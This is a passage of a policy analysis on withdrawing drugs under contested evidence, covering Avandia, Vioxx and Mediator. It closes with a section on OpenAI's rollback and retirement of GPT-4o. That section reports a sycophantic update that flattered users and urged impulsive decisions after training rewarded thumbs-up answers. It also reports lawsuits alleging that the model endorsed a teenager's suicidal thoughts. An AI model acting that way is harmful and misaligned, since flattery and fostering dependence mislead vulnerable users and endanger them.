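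But this argument does not apply to people who have never taken the drug. According to Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*, the regulator decided there was too little evidence to keep Tavneos on the market. Existing patients can get it until 22 May 2027, but doctors are not to start new patients on it. Patients' reliance on a drug is a good reason to withdraw it gradually, but a weaker reason to keep selling it to everybody.

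Companies also have a claim to fair treatment. They may have spent years and large sums on trials to earn an approval, and few would invest as much if a regulator could cancel it on slight evidence. This is a reason to give them a hearing before they lose the approval for good. It is less clear that they should be allowed to keep selling the drug in the meantime, though a temporary halt can do lasting damage. Few American doctors went back to Avandia after the FDA lifted its restrictions.

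The risk of false alarms is a stronger argument. Regulators watch thousands of drugs for many possible harms, so some harmless drugs will look dangerous by chance.

However, the sponsor usually holds the best data and profits from delay. If a drug stays on sale while its safety is in doubt, the company best able to resolve the doubt earns money by leaving it unresolved. Merck had its analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials a year before the Vioxx label changed. The FDA argued similarly that keeping Tavneos on sale while Amgen reanalysed the data would give other companies an incentive to deceive the agency and ask for a second chance when caught. Placing the burden of proof on the sponsor would give it a reason to run the missing trial quickly.

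The division of the burden of proof in Hess & Clark is a sensible compromise, and Artegodan has a similar first step. Requiring the regulator to produce solid new evidence screens out most false alarms, and the company, which holds the data, then has to answer that evidence. The evidence can be weaker when patients would lose little if the suspicion were wrong, as with Avandia, because they could take pioglitazone instead. The main weakness is that the process is slow. A deadline for the decision, with no new patients starting the drug until it is made, would deal with much of this problem.

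### Why regulators bargain

The FDA usually asks a company to withdraw a drug before it starts a formal proceeding. The company can compare the cost of contesting the request with the sales it would keep. According to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*, Tavneos brought in $459 million in 2025, which is about $38 million a month. At that rate, Amgen would sell about $115 million of the drug in the three months between the FDA's proposal to withdraw it and the deadline for Amgen's evidence. Not all of that is profit, but it would cover large legal fees.

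A contested withdrawal occupies FDA staff for years. In October 2000 the agency proposed to withdraw two poultry antibiotics because they contributed to drug-resistant infections in people. Abbott gave up its product within months. Bayer contested the withdrawal of its drug, Baytril, and the FDA did not issue its final order until July 2005.

Both sides therefore have reasons to settle. The company can avoid an official finding against its drug and negotiate time to run down its stocks. The FDA gets the drug off the market sooner. It may instead accept a restriction, since it can impose a REMS without the hearing that a withdrawal requires. But a company willing to contest a withdrawal can use the prospect of a long hearing to get milder terms, especially if the drug sells well.

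The threat of lawsuits, however, gives companies a reason to stop selling a drug when the FDA asks. If they keep selling it, people it later injures have a much stronger case. This may help explain why Pfizer gave up Bextra without a hearing, while the owners of Makena and Tavneos fought. The disputes over those two drugs were mainly about whether they worked, and patients rarely sue because a drug did nothing for them.

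A company loses bargaining power as a withdrawal proceeding nears its end. In March 2023, five months after the Makena hearing, Covis offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily if it could phase out sales over several months. The FDA refused and ordered the withdrawal to take effect immediately.

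## Countries that decided differently on the same drug

In August 2026 Tavneos lost its licence in Europe but was still on sale in the United States, although regulators in both places were judging the same trial. When two agencies reach different decisions on nearly the same evidence, much of the difference must come from factors outside the science, such as their legal powers or the other treatments on sale.

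The comparison is rough because countries may use the same drug at different doses, for different illnesses or in different patients. For example, Europe initially licensed Avandia only as an addition to older diabetes drugs, while American doctors could prescribe it as a patient's first treatment.

### How often countries disagree

Few withdrawn drugs disappear from every market. In a 2015 review of 95 such drugs, Onakpoya and colleagues found that only 26 (27%) had reportedly left the market in every country where they were sold. In the larger Oxford review of 462 products, 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide and 179 (39%) in only one country.

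These counts overstate the disagreement, since a country cannot withdraw a drug it never approved. Some of the remaining difference comes from a lack of regulatory capacity. European countries withdrew 309 of the 462 products and African countries only 63. By the World Health Organization's estimate, 39% of African countries lack adequate means to regulate medicines, and many license imported drugs that other countries have assessed.

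Comparisons of Britain and the United States do not consistently show that either country withdraws drugs more readily. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a 1984 review that found no difference in how often the two countries withdrew drugs. A later study of 26 drugs withdrawn between 1971 and 1992 found that the United States had removed drugs sooner after launch, and attributed this to stricter and slower American approval.

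### Avandia in September 2010

The EMA and the FDA shared data throughout their reviews of Avandia and announced their decisions at the same time, on 23 September 2010.

The European Medicines Agency (2010) concluded that the accumulated data supported an increased risk to the heart from Avandia. Europe already barred the drug for patients with certain heart conditions, and the agency could find no further way to reduce the risk. It had reason to doubt the existing limits, because that August it had checked the records of British family doctors and estimated that about 8% of patients on Avandia had a heart condition that should have ruled the drug out. In July, its outside advisers had also found no group of patients better suited to Avandia than to pioglitazone.

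Janet Woodcock of the FDA explained the American decision in a 12-page memo. Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* quotes her as calling the evidence of harm "not robust or consistent", though she saw several worrying signals and nothing reliable to refute them. She gave three reasons for restricting the drug instead of removing it:

- The size of the risk, and whether it existed at all, was still an open question until someone re-examined the RECORD trial.
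- Some patients needed a drug of this type but could not take pioglitazone, or had a reason to avoid it, such as an earlier bladder cancer.
- Some people already taking Avandia might want to continue once they knew the risk.

FDA and EMA officials played down their different decisions on rosiglitazone (Avandia). WBUR's *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill* (2010) reports that FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg pointed to her agency's unusual powers to restrict a drug. Hans-Georg Eichler, the EMA's senior medical officer, cited different health care systems, laws and starting points. *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) traces those starting points to the drug's first approvals. The table combines that paper's account with the agencies' records.

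| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | 2000, only alongside older diabetes drugs and not with insulin | 1999, including as a first treatment |
| Use with insulin | Allowed from late 2007 | Approved in 2003, advised against from 2007 |
| Spring 2010 | Commission renewed the licence | On sale with a boxed warning |
| September 2010 | EMA recommended suspension, which became binding in December | FDA announced restrictions |
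| Evidence that could change the decision | Convincing data identifying patients who would benefit | A re-examination of RECORD |
| Later | Licence expired in 2015 | FDA lifted the limits in 2013 |

The agencies decided differently partly because they had different options left. The FDA still had a severe step available between a boxed warning and withdrawal, while Europe had already used most of its milder options. But the agencies also disagreed about the drug. Pouwels and van Grootheest point out that the FDA's decision implied that some patients would gain more than they risked, whereas the EMA could not find any such group. Steven Nissen sided with the EMA on this point, telling the Associated Press that "there are no patients who only respond to Avandia" (Perrone, 2010, *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill*).

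Europe had not always been the stricter of the two. In 2007 the FDA pooled trial results and found that patients who took Avandia with insulin had more heart failure and more heart problems from poor blood supply. It advised against the combination, but later that year the European Medicines Agency (EMA) removed its own ban on it. In March 2010 the EMA's committee still judged that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, according to the agency's *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after the authorisation*. Six months later it reached the opposite conclusion. The review that led to this reversal began after Graham's Medicare study and Nissen's updated analysis came out on the same day in June.

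The two decisions had much the same result for most patients. The FDA (2011) reported that the number of Americans filling a prescription for rosiglitazone fell from 235,500 in January 2010 to about 119,000 in October. These are probably monthly counts, which would explain why they are well below the 600,000 users reported that September. Publicity probably caused most of the fall, because the FDA announced its decision only at the end of September and retail pharmacies could sell the drug until November 2011. AJMC reports that use eventually dropped to a few thousand patients.

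The American limits on Avandia also loosened between the announcement and the final rules. In September 2010 the FDA said that new patients could get the drug only if they were unable to take pioglitazone. Under the 2011 rules, they could also get it if they did not want to take pioglitazone after talking to their doctor.

The company did not apply to renew its suspended European licence, which expired on 11 July 2015, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Avandia*. American approvals have no expiry date, so the company could keep selling the drug there without asking for a new decision. Avandia has since left the American market too, according to Unbound Medicine's drug guide. In Canada, GSK stopped selling the 4 mg tablets in December 2020, giving "business reasons", according to Health Product Shortages Canada's *Discontinuation report AVANDIA* (2020).

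### Troglitazone: two months in Britain, three years in America

Troglitazone, an earlier diabetes drug of the same type as Avandia, could cause fatal liver failure. In trials before approval, 48 of 2,510 patients (1.9%) had liver enzyme levels more than three times the upper limit of normal, a sign of liver damage. Parke-Davis began selling it in the United States as Rezulin in March 1997, and Glaxo Wellcome launched it in Britain as Romozin that October.

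British sales ended in December, after two months, because of deaths in the United States and Japan, where the drug stayed on sale. The Independent reported six deaths, all in those two countries, and 130 cases of liver damage.

The FDA responded to the same reports with stronger warnings and advice to test patients' livers regularly. The consumer group Public Citizen compared the records of 160 patients at one teaching hospital with the testing the label required, and reported serious non-compliance. Even so, an FDA panel concluded in March 1999 that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Relias Media's *With demise of Rezulin, FDA suggests alternatives*. A spokesman for the American Diabetes Association told the panel that the drug had been very useful for many patients.

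The FDA asked Parke-Davis to withdraw troglitazone on 21 March 2000, two years and three months after the British withdrawal. By then the agency had approved Avandia and pioglitazone (sold as Actos), which it said offered the same benefits without the same risk, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *REZULIN WITHDRAWN FROM MARKET*. The availability of these alternatives thus helped end American sales of troglitazone.

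Britain may have moved faster because it had much less to lose by withdrawing troglitazone. Only about 5,000 people there were taking it, whereas roughly two million people took it in Britain, the United States and Japan over its time on sale. Few British patients had come to rely on it, and Glaxo Wellcome was losing only the customers it had gained in two months. A lack of alternatives does not explain the difference, because in 1997 neither Britain nor the United States had another drug of this type.

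### Metamizole: withdrawn, brought back and withdrawn again

Metamizole, also called dipyrone, is a painkiller that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The first recorded death from it was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. India did not ban it until 2013. Other countries kept it on sale with new warnings, and some withdrew only the products that combined it with other drugs.

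Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that the reaction may be more common in some countries than in others, though researchers dispute this. If it affected one user in 2,000 in one country and one in 200,000 in another, a million users would have 500 cases in the first and five in the second. Both regulators could then be right about their own patients. But differences between populations cannot easily explain why Sweden changed its decision twice in 25 years.

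Price may also matter, because a cheap painkiller is harder to give up where patients cannot afford the alternatives. Onakpoya and colleagues cite research linking a country's ability to restrict dangerous drugs to its national income.

### Which explanations hold up

The availability of alternatives is the best-supported explanation, but mainly for timing. The FDA had the same legal powers over troglitazone in 2000 as in 1997, but by 2000 there were more liver cases and patients had other drugs to take. Alternatives cannot explain the split over Avandia, because pioglitazone was on sale in both places, but they help explain why Avandia use nearly vanished in both.

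Legal powers influenced which step each agency chose. Scrip's *US/EU Avandia decisions varied because of "toolbox", says FDA expert* reports the same explanation Hamburg gave. However, the FDA's safety office and new drugs office also disagreed about Avandia, even though they worked under the same law and had the same data and alternatives. The safety office argued in 2007 that the possible harm was serious enough to outweigh the uncertainty. The disagreement between the offices is good evidence that tolerance of risk matters in its own right, and Pouwels and van Grootheest conclude that weighing the benefits and risks was mainly subjective.

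A regulator's closeness to the sponsor may help explain why Mediator stayed on sale in Servier's home country for six years after the company gave up its licences in Spain and Italy, but regulators do not always favour domestic companies. GSK is British, yet before the European decision on Avandia the British regulator said that the drug "no longer has a place on the UK market", according to *BMJ Recommends Pulling Avandia*. Pressure from a sponsor can still affect a particular decision. In November 1996, the FDA took a doctor off its review of troglitazone after Parke-Davis complained about his language. The advisers who backed approval the next month did not see his report.

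Who pays for a drug probably also matters, because an insurer can reduce its use without a safety ruling. But France kept paying for Mediator, and the Avandia decisions are not a clear test of this explanation, because neither agency cited cost among its reasons.

Regulators may seem to differ partly because they are dealing with different companies, and a company's willingness to fight a withdrawal may matter more than its nationality. Different companies sold troglitazone in Britain and the United States. Tavneos also had different sellers in Europe and the United States, and Amgen, the US seller, resisted more than the European sellers did.

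### Does one withdrawal lead to others?

New Zealand, India and other countries banned Avandia soon after the EMA acted on it, according to Public Citizen's *FDA's rejection of our Avandia ban translates to more harm to patients*. They may have followed Europe's lead or reached the same conclusion from the same studies. But about a year after the European announcement, the FDA rejected a petition for a ban that Public Citizen had filed in October 2008.

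The FDA also kept troglitazone on the market after Britain withdrew it, though it strengthened the drug's warnings that same month. News from abroad may not reach the people who need it, as happened in France with Spain's 2003 report on Mediator.

Disagreement between countries can produce useful evidence when the harm is severe and easy to count. Asthma deaths fell markedly in New Zealand after the inhaled drug fenoterol left the market there. Onakpoya and colleagues treat this fall as evidence that the drug had been causing deaths. The split over Avandia was much less informative because use of the drug collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic, leaving little difference in exposure to compare.

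The split decisions that produce this evidence leave some patients worse off. If the suspicion is right, people in the slower country suffer harm that their regulator could have prevented, and if it is wrong, people in the faster country lose a useful drug. Requiring every regulator to follow the first withdrawal would spread one agency's mistake everywhere. A better rule would require a regulator that keeps such a drug on sale to publish its reasons by a fixed date, including which patients it thinks still benefit. Woodcock's memo on Avandia gave roughly this kind of explanation on the day of the European announcement, and it let outsiders see that the agencies disagreed about whether any patients still needed the drug.

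## Estimates of deaths caused by delay

When a harmful drug stays on sale, some people have heart attacks or die who otherwise would not have. Nobody can pick these people out if the illness is a common one, so researchers estimate their number from three figures:

excess cases = person-years of use × usual yearly rate of the event × (relative risk − 1)

Suppose patients take a drug for a total of one million person-years, and 10 in 1,000 similar people normally have a heart attack each year. Without the drug, these patients would have 10,000 heart attacks. If the drug's relative risk is 1.34, they would have 13,400 while taking it, an excess of 3,400.

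The figure of 1.34 is the Kaiser study's estimate for Vioxx at any dose, compared with past use of painkillers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.82, which changes the answer a great deal:

| Relative risk | Excess cases per million person-years |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | −200 |
| 1.34 | 3,400 |
| 1.82 | 8,200 |

Small errors in the relative risk matter most when it is close to 1. A change from 1.34 to 1.44 is an increase of only 7%, but it raises the excess risk by 29%.

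### Vioxx: 88,000 to 140,000 cases

The best-known estimate is that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. David Graham and his co-authors published it with the Kaiser results, but they took the relative risks from Merck's trials, using 5 from VIGOR for doses above 25 mg and 2 from APPROVe for lower doses. American pharmacies had dispensed about 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose. Graham's team used two figures for the usual rate of heart attacks, 7.9 per 1,000 person-years from a trial of Celebrex and 12.4 from the study of Tennessee's Medicaid patients.

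Their totals imply about 7.3 million person-years of use, or 25 days per prescription. The calculation then works out roughly like this:

| Dose | Person-years | Relative risk − 1 | Excess cases at 7.9 per 1,000 | Excess cases at 12.4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg or less | 6.0 million | 1 | 47,500 | 74,600 |
| More than 25 mg | 1.3 million | 4 | 40,600 | 63,700 |
| Total | 7.3 million | | 88,100 | 138,300 |

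On these assumptions, the high dose accounted for less than a fifth of prescriptions but nearly half of the harm. Moving every high-dose patient to 25 mg would have prevented about a third of the excess cases without withdrawing the drug.

The estimate counts heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths together, though it is often quoted as a number of deaths. Graham told the Senate that 30% to 40% of the people affected "probably died", which would be about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), the Kaiser study, reported that 27% of cases were fatal, which would give 24,000 to 38,000. Neither APPROVe nor VIGOR had a clear excess of deaths, though both were too small to rule one out.

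Graham's superior Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, called the estimate "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the available data could not support any such estimate, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*.

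The formula is standard and the relative risks came from randomised trials, so "junk science" is unfair. But the range is too narrow, because it reflects uncertainty about the usual rate of heart attacks and none about the relative risks. APPROVe's confidence interval for the relative risk of clot-related events was 1.19 to 3.11. Even at the lower usual rate, that would put the number of excess cases among patients on 25 mg or less between 9,000 and 100,000.

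The usual rates may also be too high. There were 8,143 cases in the Kaiser study over about 2.3 million person-years, or 3.5 per 1,000 person-years. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 39,000 excess cases. That estimate is probably too low, because most people in the study took ibuprofen or naproxen, and Vioxx users tended to be older.

The naproxen dispute has little effect on the estimated total. If naproxen prevents 14% of heart attacks, as the pooled studies suggested, the relative risk for high-dose Vioxx falls from 5 to 4.3, and the total falls by about 8%.

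Graham had also used the Kaiser results to make a much lower estimate of 27,785 cases between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). He called this figure "extremely conservative" in his testimony. The evidence supports an estimate in the tens of thousands of cases, but it does not establish whether the number was closer to 30,000 or 130,000.

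### Mediator: 500 to 2,000 deaths

Estimates for Mediator start from patients followed by the French health insurance fund (CNAMTS). Its *Note complémentaire destinée à l’Afssaps* (2010), written for the medicines agency (then called Afssaps), covers 303,336 people who took the drug in 2006. By the end of 2009, 597 of them had been in hospital with a leaking heart valve or disease in more than one valve, and 64 of those patients had died by July 2010.

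The epidemiologist Catherine Hill used these figures to estimate deaths among everyone who had ever taken Mediator. Afssaps' *Compte rendu de la réunion du lundi 15 Novembre 2010* (2010) sets out her steps:

1. Servier sold 145 million boxes between 1976 and 2009. At 20 boxes a year for an average of 2.8 years, that is about 2.6 million people.
2. If they died at the same rate as the 2006 users, there would be about 550 deaths over 4.4 years.
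3. Many of the 2006 users had started earlier. Allowing for that extends the period to 5.5 years and raises the total to 690.
4. Mediator users were 3.1 times as likely as other people with diabetes to go into hospital with valve disease. If the same ratio applies to deaths, the drug caused 2.1 of every 3.1 deaths, or about 465.

The agency rounded this to 500 and called it a minimum. The calculation leaves out later deaths, deaths without a hospital stay and all deaths from pulmonary hypertension. The fund found 99 users in hospital with pulmonary hypertension, of whom 22 died, but the hospital codes could not be used to tell how many of these cases had another cause. Hill also assumed that valve disease caused by Mediator was no deadlier than other valve disease, which may be wrong because the drug often damages several valves. Of the patients who had two or three valves replaced, 16% died,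 compared with 5% of those who had only the aortic valve replaced.

In 2012 two other epidemiologists, Agnès Fournier and Mahmoud Zureik, used the same insurance data to estimate 1,300 deaths. They assumed that the risk began after 30 boxes, and scaled up the 597 hospital patients by the number of boxes sold to people past that point. This gave about 4,500 patients, and they attributed 3,100 of these cases to the drug. Based on a North American study, they assumed that valve disease would kill 43% of the 3,100.

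Three Servier employees disputed this estimate in their *Letter to the Editor*, arguing that the 30-box threshold was arbitrary and that 43% was too high. The same North American research also gave a figure of 26%, which would give about 800 deaths. Among the French patients, valve disease had killed only 7.7% (46 of 597), a rate that would give about 240 deaths. The 26% figure is a reasonable alternative, but 7.7% is much too low for a lifetime total because it counts only deaths within a few years, and most of the patients were still alive.

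Hill started from the same data as Fournier and Zureik and estimated a similar number of hospital patients harmed by the drug, 3,500 compared with their 3,100. The large difference between their death totals, which the employees also thought telling, comes almost entirely from how long each calculation follows those patients. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, Fournier and Zureik said their own figure could be too low because it leaves out people who took fewer than 30 boxes, or too high because some damaged valves may recover once a patient stops the drug.

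| Estimate | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Early rough calculation | About 30 deaths a year, multiplied by 30 years on sale | 500–1,000 |
| Hill, 2010 | Deaths among 2006 users, scaled up to all users from 1976 to 2009 and counted for about 5.5 years | About 500 |
| Fournier and Zureik, 2012 | Hospital patients scaled up by boxes sold from 1976 to 2009, with an assumed share who die | 1,300 |
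| French inspectors, 2011 | Range from the studies then available | 500–2,000 |

*Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011) gives the upper figure of 2,000. It probably comes from an earlier study by Fournier and Zureik. Blitz Quotidiano, citing Le Figaro, reports that this study estimated 1,000 to 2,000 deaths and that Afssaps did not mention it when announcing the figure of 500. Afssaps' *Etudes sur les données de remboursement de l’Assurance Maladie (SNIIRAM)* (2010) had named Fournier, Zureik and Hill as the experts behind that figure.

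### Why compensation claims give a different number

By 31 July 2026, experts at France's compensation office had examined 9,800 claims over Mediator and attributed the illness to the drug in 3,997 of them, according to Servier (2026). The company had offered 4,549 patients a total of €293.4 million. These figures cannot confirm or refute the estimates of deaths, because most of the claims concern injuries, with an average permanent disability of 12%, and some people harmed by the drug may never have applied.

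An expert assessing a claim judges whether the drug plausibly caused one patient's illness, while an epidemiologist estimates how many fewer people would have fallen ill without the drug and does not need to know which ones. Hill makes this distinction in *Mortalité attribuable au benfluorex (Mediator®)* (2011). Because of this difference, even a perfect set of claims would not match a statistical estimate.

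With a relative risk of 3.1, the drug caused about 68 of every 100 cases among its users. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, there is a 68% chance that the drug caused any given patient's case, so a court that requires causation to be "more likely than not" would compensate all 100. With a relative risk of 1.34, the drug caused about 25 of every 100 cases, and the same court would compensate nobody. A drug like Vioxx or Avandia could therefore injure thousands of people, none of whom could prove it from statistics alone. Mediator claimants were in a better position because the drug leaves unusual damage that a specialist can recognise.

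The same confusion delayed action on Mediator. French pharmacovigilance staff graded each report by how likely the drug was to be the cause, and "doubtful" was the most common grade. In their inspection, Bensadon and colleagues found that staff had come to treat doubtful cases as if the drug had not caused them, and left them out when calculating risk. If each of 100 cases has a 25% chance of being due to the drug, the drug probably caused about 25 of them, but this practice would count none. The inspectors recommended ending the use of these grades in official inquiries.

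### Avandia: a different toll from each analysis

For Avandia, the number of excess heart attacks depends on which analysis one believes. The table applies each estimate to one million person-years, with a usual rate of 10 heart attacks per 1,000:

| Analysis | Relative risk or similar ratio (95% interval) | Excess heart attacks (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 4,300 (300 to 9,800) |
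| RECORD, 2009 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1,400 (−2,000 to 6,300) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020, patient-level data | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1,700 (−800 to 5,100) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020, with published totals added | 1.09 | 900 |

Multiplying the number of users by the 2007 figure gives a toll almost five times as large as multiplying it by the lowest figure from 2020, though both calculations are arithmetically correct.

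Estimates of deaths vary even more. In Graham's Medicare study, older patients taking Avandia had a higher death rate than those taking pioglitazone. If Avandia caused the whole difference, it caused 4,500 extra deaths per million person-years. The RECORD trial had no excess deaths. Heart failure is the least disputed part of the toll, but it got much less attention than heart attacks. The Medicare rates imply 9,400 extra cases of heart failure per million person-years compared with pioglitazone.

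### How much of the toll was due to delay

The figures so far cover all the harm a drug did while it was on sale, including harm that happened before anyone could have known about it. Estimating the harm due to delay requires choosing a date when action was justified and counting only the cases after it.

Vioxx was on sale for about 64 months. If its use was spread evenly over that time, the estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases comes to about 1,400 to 2,200 a month.

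| Possible date for withdrawal | Months until the actual withdrawal | Excess cases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000, when the FDA received the VIGOR results | 51 | 70,000–112,000 |
| April 2002, when the label warning appeared | 29 | 40,000–63,000 |
| August 2004, when Graham presented the Kaiser results | 1 | About 2,000 |

Delay accounts for most of the deaths attributed to Vioxx or almost none of them, depending on the date from which the delay is counted. April 2002 is easier to defend as a starting date than June 2000, because by the later date Merck's placebo-controlled trials, taken together, also pointed to harm.

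The French inspectors thought the agency should have acted on Mediator in 1999. CNAMTS quoted an early, rough calculation of about 30 deaths a year in recent years. At that rate, the delay between the February 1999 report and the suspension in November 2009 caused roughly 300 deaths.

### What patients would have taken instead

These figures also assume that patients taken off the drug would have switched to something harmless. That is nearly true of Mediator, which did little for diabetes. But patients taken off Vioxx would usually have taken another painkiller, and some of those carry risks too.

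The table uses the Kaiser study's odds ratios to show how many cases of serious heart disease a switch from Vioxx would have prevented per million person-years, at the usual rate of 10 per 1,000:

| Instead of Vioxx (1.34) | Odds ratio against past use (95% interval) | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 0.84 (0.67–1.04) | 5,000 |
| No prescribed painkiller | 1 | 3,400 |
| Ibuprofen | 1.06 (0.96–1.17) | 2,800 |
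| Naproxen | 1.14 (1.00–1.30) | 2,000 |
| Diclofenac | 1.60 (0.92–2.79) | −2,600 |

Switching to diclofenac might have made things worse, though the interval for diclofenac is wide. Many patients would probably have moved to Celebrex, the most common alternative to Vioxx, but the figure for it is almost certainly too favourable, given the results of the polyp trial halted in December 2004. Patients who moved to Bextra had to switch again when Pfizer withdrew it in April 2005.

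Replacement drugs can also cause other kinds of harm. Judging by VIGOR, moving about 4,000 patients from high-dose Vioxx to naproxen would have meant 16 fewer heart attacks but 21 additional serious stomach complications, unless doctors also prescribed a drug to protect the stomach.

### When to remove a drug under uncertainty

A regulator has to decide before anyone can make these estimates with confidence, and a simple rule shows how sure it needs to be. Let p be the probability that the harm is real. If it is real, each month of waiting does patients an amount of harm H, net of the drug's benefits. If it is not real, patients lose a benefit B for each month without the drug. H and B are measured in the same units, such as serious illnesses.

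The expected cost of waiting a month is p × H, and the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × B. Removal is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to p > B / (B + H).

If H is 300 and B is 100, the threshold is 100/400, or 25%. Above that, the regulator should remove the drug even if the harm is probably not real, because a mistaken delay is three times as bad as a mistaken removal. With H unchanged, the threshold falls to about 3% if patients have a good alternative and B is only 10, and rises to 75% if the drug is hard to replace and B is 900. A regulator that waits until it is 95% sure is acting as if wrongly removing a drug were 19 times as bad as wrongly leaving it on sale.

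In VIGOR, the threshold depends heavily on how much worse one considers a heart attack than a serious stomach complication. If a heart attack is three times as bad and Vioxx caused all 16 extra heart attacks, they count as 48 complications, against 21 that it prevented. H is then 27 and B is 21, so the threshold is 44%. If a heart attack is only twice as bad, the threshold is 66%. Reasonable people could have agreed on the probability of harm in 2000 and still disagreed about whether to withdraw the high dose.

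The rule leaves out the value of waiting for better data. Suppose p is 30%, H is 300, B is 100, and a study will settle the question in six months. Patients would otherwise go on using the drug for another five years. The expected costs are:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the drug for good | 0.7 × 100 × 60 months | 4,200 |
| Keep it on sale until the study reports, then decide | 0.3 × 300 × 6 months | 540 |
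| Suspend it until the study reports, then decide | 0.7 × 100 × 6 months | 420 |

Permanent removal is by far the worst choice here, even though p is above the 25% threshold. Suspension is slightly better than waiting, but only if the study goes ahead without sales and patients can return to the drug afterwards. Neither condition is guaranteed. The FDA halted the key Avandia trial, and few doctors went back to prescribing the drug.

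Waiting is also a good choice only if the study's results arrive on time. In this example, keeping the drug on sale becomes worse than removing it for good if the results take more than about 47 months. The French authorities waited more than ten years for better evidence on Mediator, a drug whose B was close to zero.

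## Removing a popular AI model on contested evidence

When a regulator withdraws a drug, pharmacies have to clear their shelves and doctors have to find patients something else. OpenAI can change the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, in about a day. It did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, which it had added to ChatGPT in May 2024, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026. Between the change and the removal, families sued the company over deaths they blamed on the model. No regulator ordered either step, and the lawsuits were still open in late 2026.

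### GPT-4o, from a bad update to retirement

The first removal was of a single update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive decisions, which the company calls sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a change in training. The company had begun rewarding the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up, and users often prefer answers that agree with them.

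Some testers had said before the launch that the updated model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early liked it. OpenAI launched it, which it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

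A fast rollback fixes only the fault that someone has noticed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to his family's lawyers, Edelson PC (2026). He died two weeks before the update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The rollback returned users to an earlier version of the same model.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company restored the model within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. Raine's parents sued OpenAI later that month, alleging that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent, endorsed his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Fortune (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations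 were but did not end them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Internal documents could confirm or refute that, as they did for some of the claims about Vioxx. A California court has since brought many of the cases together in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen in July 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers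 expected at least 50. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published by the local news site Focal News, put the number at 33 in December.

| Date | Signal or action | Alleged or established |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | The death is established; the model's part in it is alleged |
| 24–29 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a sycophantic update and withdraws it | Established; OpenAI admits the fault |
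| August 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o and restores it within 24 hours | Established |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | Alleged; OpenAI denies causing the death |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes figures on users in distress | OpenAI's own estimates |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits | Alleged |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Established |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight US states sue OpenAI | Alleged |

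The states coordinated their suits but filed them separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

OpenAI limited the use of GPT-4o before retiring it. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. This resembles restricting a drug's use among the people thought to be most at risk.

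The retirement came ten months after Raine's death and less than six months after his parents sued. OpenAI (2026) explained the decision by saying that newer models now had the qualities users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It did not give safety as a reason. The share was low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If 300 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would still be 300,000 people. As with many voluntary drug withdrawals, nobody had to rule on whether the product did harm.

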